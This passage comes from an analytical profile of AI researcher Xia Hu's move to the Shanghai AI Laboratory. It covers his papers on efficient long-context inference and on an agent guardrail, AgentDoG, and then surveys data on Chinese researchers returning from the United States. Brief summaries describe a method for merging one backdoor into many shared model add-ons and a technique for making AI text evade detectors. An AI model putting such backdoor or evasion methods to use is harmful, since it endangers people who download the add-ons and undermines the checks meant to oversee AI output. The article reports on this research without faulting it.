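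- **Hidden backdoors:** Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, studied the small add-on files that people share to customise a model. An attacker can train a backdoor once and merge it into many useful add-ons, which keep their useful abilities and so attract downloads.

The backdoor study is the closest of the three to AI safety, because it concerns deliberate harm through a widely shared system. Like the other two, though, it deals with danger that comes from people. It does not cover the possibility that a model might itself deceive its users, which is central to the Shanghai laboratory's work.

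*MASH*, a 2026 paper by Gu, Li and Xia Hu, describes a way to rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors mistake it for human writing, with an average success rate of 92%. This could be a different Xia Hu, since neither Gu nor Li appears on the other papers listed with it.

### From explaining answers to explaining actions

The best example of Hu's work in Shanghai on trustworthy AI is *AgentDoG*. Hu was a scientific director of the project, and the paper lists the laboratory as its only institution. Most guardrails, the programs that watch an AI system for unsafe behaviour, label an action simply as safe or unsafe. *AgentDoG* also identifies the type of risk, traces an unsafe action to its trigger, and flags actions that seem safe but make no sense. For instance, booking a meeting room nobody asked for does no harm, but it shows that the agent has misunderstood something and may make a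 worse mistake next time.

The team compared *AgentDoG* with other models on three sets of safe-or-unsafe judgements and reported that it achieved the best results to date. The team tested the finer diagnosis on its own benchmark, ATBench. That comparison is less informative because *AgentDoG* and ATBench share a classification of risks, which rival guardrails were not designed to use. The laboratory has released the models and data, so other researchers can test the models on different cases.

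The question behind *FaithLM* is easier to answer here. When *AgentDoG* attributes an action to one sentence, a researcher can delete that sentence, run the agent again and see whether it still takes the action. The earlier deletion test works here because the suspected cause is in the text, but it would not work for a cause inside the model, such as a habit from training.

### The January 2026 lecture

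Hefei University of Technology announced a talk by Hu for 9 January 2026, the only one from the Shanghai period with a public abstract. It was about the cost of running LLMs on long texts, such as medical articles. Hu's starting point was that LLMs tolerate small calculation errors surprisingly well, so engineers can save a great deal by calculating less precisely. The abstract describes two applications of this idea.

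The first deals with position. A model learns to handle distances between words only up to the length of its training texts, and it performs badly on longer ones. Hu proposed recording the positions of distant words more coarsely. Suppose a model can handle distances up to 4,096 words, and a program divides larger distances by eight and rounds down. A word 20,000 places back is then recorded as 2,500 places back, which is within the model's range. The model can't distinguish 20,000 places from 20,003 by position alone, but that rarely matters at such distances. According to the abstract, this extends the usable length at least eightfold.

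The second deals with memory. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each word so that it does not have to recalculate them. These results usually take 16 bits per number, while Hu's method uses 2, one-eighth as many.

For example, a model with 32 layers that stores two lists of 4,096 numbers per layer for each word holds 262,144 numbers per word. For a text of 32,768 words, these numbers take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 2 gigabytes at 2 bits each. A 2-bit number can take only four values, so the program also has to record what those values stand for. If every 32 numbers share two extra 16-bit values for this purpose, each number takes 3 bits in total, and the saving falls from 8 times to about 5.3 times.

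The abstract also gives a 3.5-fold gain in speed. This closely matches *KIVI*, a 2024 paper on 2-bit storage with Hu as last author, which reported throughput gains of 2.35 to 3.47 times. Throughput is the total text a machine produces for all its users. The gains come largely from using the saved memory to serve more people at once, so a single user should not expect an answer 3.5 times sooner. Total memory use fell by a factor of 2.6, much less than eight, because the model's parameters still take up space.

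Hu's abstract says these savings come "without sacrificing performance", but their earlier research gives some reason for caution. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), which Hu co-authored, found that compressed models did about as well as the originals on familiar data but significantly worse on unfamiliar data. The finding concerns shrinking the models themselves, not the stored results, so it may not carry over. It does show why an average score is not enough for medical use, where one misread dose in a long document could matter more than hundreds of correct answers.

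The lecture addressed trust only in discussing health chatbots, which sometimes invent facts. Hu proposed reducing this by retrieving relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. A longer context helps because it fits more documents. Retrieval still depends on finding the right documents and on the model weighing them properly when they conflict. *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another paper Hu co-wrote, addresses the second problem by training models on 22,200 doctor–patient dialogues. The models improved at ranking evidence by 16.1% in single exchanges but only 4.1% in longer ones.

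### Public statements on safety and regulation

No interview, panel discussion or speech has come to light in which Hu discusses the AI-45° Law, catastrophic risks from AI such as loss of human control, or how China and other governments should regulate AI and manage those risks. Hu may still have discussed these subjects publicly, since remarks at Chinese conferences often leave no written record and search engines may cover some events poorly.

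The nearest substitutes are passages in joint papers, which Hu endorsed only as one of many authors. The *LoRATK* abstract calls for "heightened security awareness" among people who share add-ons for models. The introduction to the 2024 version of *FaithLM* argues that opaque commercial models conflict with rules such as the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and that high-stakes fields such as healthcare need explanations.

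The case for explanations in healthcare is strong, but *FaithLM* would only partly satisfy a rule requiring them. A patient who asks why a model refused them a treatment wants the model's actual reason. *FaithLM* would provide a possible reason generated by another model, along with evidence that the first model's answer changes when it is given the opposite reason.

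## How the move compares with other returns to China

Hu is one of several established AI researchers who have left the United States for China since 2020. Analysts call them returnees, meaning Chinese-born researchers who take a post in China after a career abroad. Most of what the public knows about returnees comes from news stories about individuals, which can report what the new employer offered and why the researcher said they moved. Measuring how common such moves are also requires counting the researchers who stayed abroad.

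### Four other AI researchers

| Researcher | Move | Field | Standing before the move | New post | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song-Chun Zhu | August 2020 | Computer vision, general AI | 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles | Founding director, Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Resources |
| Guo-Jun Qi | Reported 2025 | Image and video generation | Former chief AI scientist, Huawei Research USA | Head of a laboratory at Westlake University, Hangzhou | Free-spirited atmosphere |
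| Haibin Ling | Announced December 2025 | Computer vision | Endowed professor, Stony Brook University | Chair professor and head of a laboratory at Westlake | Freedom to try unusual research |
| Su Hao | Announced April 2026 | 3D vision, robotics | Co-author of PointNet, a landmark paper in 3D vision | First dean of a new institute at Fudan University, Shanghai | Shared research aims |
| Xia Hu | Probably 2025 | Machine learning, trustworthy AI | Full professor and center director, Rice | Assistant to the director and leading scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | None known |

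Zhu's reasons are the best documented. Thao and Ngo (2025) report in *‘I have to do it’* that Zhu told a friend China was offering "resources that I could never get in the United States". Beijing's city government agreed to fund the new institute, and people close to Zhu put the research money at several hundred million dollars over five years. Thao and Ngo also mention that an earlier grant from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had drawn American suspicion, and that Zhu's daughter was going to skate for China at the 2022 Winter Olympics. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, present Zhu's departure as part of an "exodus" that US investigations caused. Zhu's move therefore fits at least three theories of why scientists return, and an outsider cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

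The other three gave reasons to do with research. In *AI expert Guo-Jun Qi leaves US for China*, the journalist Ling Xin quotes Qi praising Westlake's atmosphere in an interview with the university. Haibin Ling said that many traditional AI fields had matured and that breakthroughs now required "less-traveled paths", according to *Top AI researcher Haibin Ling quits US post to join China's Westlake* (Linh, 2026). Su said that "Fudan is doing exactly what I want to do" in an announcement by Fudan University (2026). These reasons may be sincere, but people who have just started a job rarely tell their employer's press office that they moved mainly because of money or a visa problem.

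Zhu, Su, Qi and Ling work mainly on computer vision, whereas Hu is known for general machine-learning tools and research on explainability. Zhu and Su took charge of new institutes, and Qi and Ling run their own university laboratories. Hu joined a state-backed laboratory that already had a director, a safety centre and a research programme, so the move looks more like a senior appointment than the start of a new organisation.

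### Why news stories cannot give a rate

Newspapers report when professors leave for China, but a professor who turns down a Chinese offer and keeps teaching in Texas isn't news. A collection of news stories therefore includes only people who left, and not all of them.

The stories also tend to be about striking people. For *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026), South China Morning Post chose ten of the "dozens" who had moved that year, on the grounds that their stories had "resonated with our readers". The list includes Ling, but also Omar Yaghi, a Nobel prizewinner born in Jordan, who isn't a returnee. Kim reports in *Coming Home* that at least 85 scientists and engineers moved from the United States to Chinese institutions between early 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025. The higher share in 2025 could mean that more people moved that year,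 or that journalists were paying more attention.

Even a complete count of returns can mislead unless it is compared with the number of people who could have returned. Suppose 50,000 Chinese-born scientists work in the United States, and 1,000 of them return to China one year and 1,220 the next. Returns have risen by 22%, but the share returning has risen only from 2% to 2.44%. If the number working in the United States had also grown by 22%, to 61,000, the share would have stayed at 2%.

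Recent Chinese graduates have similarly become more likely to leave the United States, though most still stay. About 15,800 people from China on temporary visas earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019. In 2023, 13,150 of them, or 83%, still lived in the United States, according to NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for those fields. The share was above 90% in the early 2000s, according to *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a 2026 brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on China's economy.

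### The 1,400 scientists who returned in 2021

According to a widely repeated figure, over 1,400 US-based Chinese scientists returned to China in 2021, 22% more than in 2020. The journalist Stephen Chen reported it in *Reverse brain drain?* without naming the study in the headline summary, but the numbers match those of Xie and colleagues. Their totals for engineering and computer science, mathematics and physical science, and life science add up to 1,415 in 2021 and 1,162 in 2020. Engineering and computer science, the group that includes AI, accounted for 298 in 2021 and 244 in 2020.

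Xie and colleagues didn't track people's travel. They searched a large database of scientific papers for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames, and counted an author as having returned if:

1. the author's first paper gave a US institution as their workplace;
2. later papers gave a Chinese institution;
3. the author had stopped listing a US institution.

They dated the return to the first paper after the author's last one with a US affiliation, and that first paper may appear well after the move.

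This method misses engineers who don't publish, and it can count an American-born scientist with a Chinese surname as a returnee. It also leaves out anyone who published in China before going abroad, so Qi, who earned a Chinese doctorate in 2009 and an American one in 2012, would probably not count. Hu would not count either if their first paper dates from their student years at Beihang. Because Xie and colleagues applied the same rules every year, the trend they found is more reliable than their total for any one year.

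Stanford's 2026 brief gives a nearly identical number, 1,409 returnees for 2022, but this is a coincidence. That count covers scientists returning from anywhere in the world who published in elite journals, mostly in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, and it has no separate figures for computer science.

### How many leading AI researchers have stayed

The most direct evidence on AI researchers comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Sheehan and Zhuang picked out 100 authors at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, who had taken their first degree in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

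Sheehan and Zhuang chose the group before anyone knew who would leave, which avoids the main fault of the news stories. But the sample is small. If it were a random draw from a much larger population, ten returns in 100 would be consistent with a true share of about 5% to 18%. The sample also leaves out people who arrived after 2019. Of the ten returnees, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors, so Hu's post at a state laboratory is unlike most of the moves in the sample.

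The newest figures are in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They sampled more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors, of whom 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. Among researchers with a first degree from China, the share working there rose from 57% to 69% over the same period.

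Ma and Yang attribute that rise mainly to researchers staying in China rather than returning from abroad, because jobs there are easier to find and US visas harder to get. The share includes researchers who have never left China.

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one person in China had made "the opposite journey". Those counted as making that journey are American-trained graduates working in China, so the ratio doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers go home.

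A study of researchers at a Chinese company found a very different pattern. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2026), at the Hoover Institution, examined 356 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. This cannot be a return rate for Chinese AI researchers in general, because people who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China. Over half of the researchers with known affiliations had never had one outside China.

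### Investigations, visas and funding

In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. According to Xie and colleagues, it mostly targeted academics over matters such as undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. Officials openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. In one prominent case, they arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

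Fear spread well beyond the people under investigation. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though not necessarily for China. Respondents volunteered, and Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the effect. Many more researchers also think about leaving than actually leave.

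The timing of the returns only partly supports this explanation. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief on the published version of the study, reports that departures to all countries rose by 75% after the Initiative began. But returns to China in the three science groups combined were already growing by about 14% a year from 2010 to 2018, and growth slowed to about 12% a year from 2018 to 2021. Growth did speed up in engineering and computer science, from about 12% to 15% a year. More than 60% of the overall increase after 2018 came in 2021, when pandemic delays may have distorted the numbers.

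Visa problems affect younger researchers most. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes researchers who avoid foreign travel because they fear US officials will not let them back in. ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) argues that high fees for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, discourage companies from hiring foreign graduates. Kim puts the new fee at $100,000. These obstacles can determine whether a new graduate stays, but they would matter much less to a professor who already had permanent residence.

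### Recruitment, family and career stage

China has meanwhile become more attractive to researchers. The Straits Times mentions a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. Sheehan and Zhuang add that China had few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago, but Chinese companies and universities now train leading models.

In *Key Takeaways* from its study of returnees, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gives "tangible" inducements from Beijing an "outsized role" compared with patriotism or racial bias. Zhu's institute is one such inducement. Students, however, give other reasons. Very few of the 1,252 Chinese graduate students surveyed in the United States in 2024 mentioned China's recruitment programmes, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Amid Declining U.S. Enrollment, Many Chinese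 Students Cite Negative Experiences*. Both findings could be right, since the best-known programme is aimed at leading scientists.

Among students who planned to go back, 41% cited family, 23% economic prospects in China and 21% discrimination in the United States. Discrimination may matter more than its ranking suggests, because students who had experienced it on campus were 4.6 times more likely to plan a return. Kim links the family motive to the one-child policy, which left many people in their thirties and forties as only children with ageing parents. This explanation may fit Qi, who was 43 when Ling Xin reported the move, better than Zhu, who was born in 1968, before the policy.

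Xie and colleagues found that junior faculty were more likely than senior faculty to consider moving abroad. Hu moved as a full professor, so evidence about students and junior staff is a poor guide to Hu's decision.

### A loss to the United States or a continuing exchange

Xie and colleagues regard the departures as a loss to American science, and research on DeepSeek's authors gives that view some support. The 80 who had ever held a US affiliation were the most accomplished group in the sample, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China. Stanford's 2026 brief suggests that returnees also improve the work of people around them. After a Chinese scientist's first paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure of the scientist's research quality rose by about 8% that year and 15% after three years.

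A gain for China is not necessarily an equal loss for the United States, because researchers in both countries can use published work. Sheehan and Zhuang give the example of Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Many American start-ups now build on the company's freely available Kimi models. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Simon (2026) argues that four decades of educational exchange have strengthened American research, and that restricting it would harm the United States more than China.

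Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) offer a less comfortable version of the exchange argument in their CSET study, *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*. They found that Gao, a physicist who joined Tsinghua University in January 2024 after some 40 years abroad, had worked with Chinese institutions for decades and in recent years had spent more than two months a year in China. The other prominent returnees they describe also had long-standing ties, including joint university posts. On this view, much of the knowledge had reached China before the scientists returned, and China may even benefit more from scientists who stay abroad and collaborate than from those who return.

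Hannas and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers who accepted a Chinese recruitment award published about 30% fewer papers after returning. Stanford's brief reports that returning chemists did better than similar colleagues who stayed in the United States, but returning life scientists did worse.

The finding about prior ties is based on a few famous cases. Many Chinese scientists who stay in the United States also collaborate with institutions in China, so without a comparison group nobody can tell whether such ties make a return more likely. Hannas and colleagues themselves call for broader research on how typical Gao's case is. Zhu, who co-founded a research institute in China in 2004 while working in Los Angeles, fits their pattern. Hu's case is less clear. Hu studied at Beihang but is not known to have held a Chinese post alongside their American ones, or to have published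 with the Shanghai laboratory's staff before December 2025.
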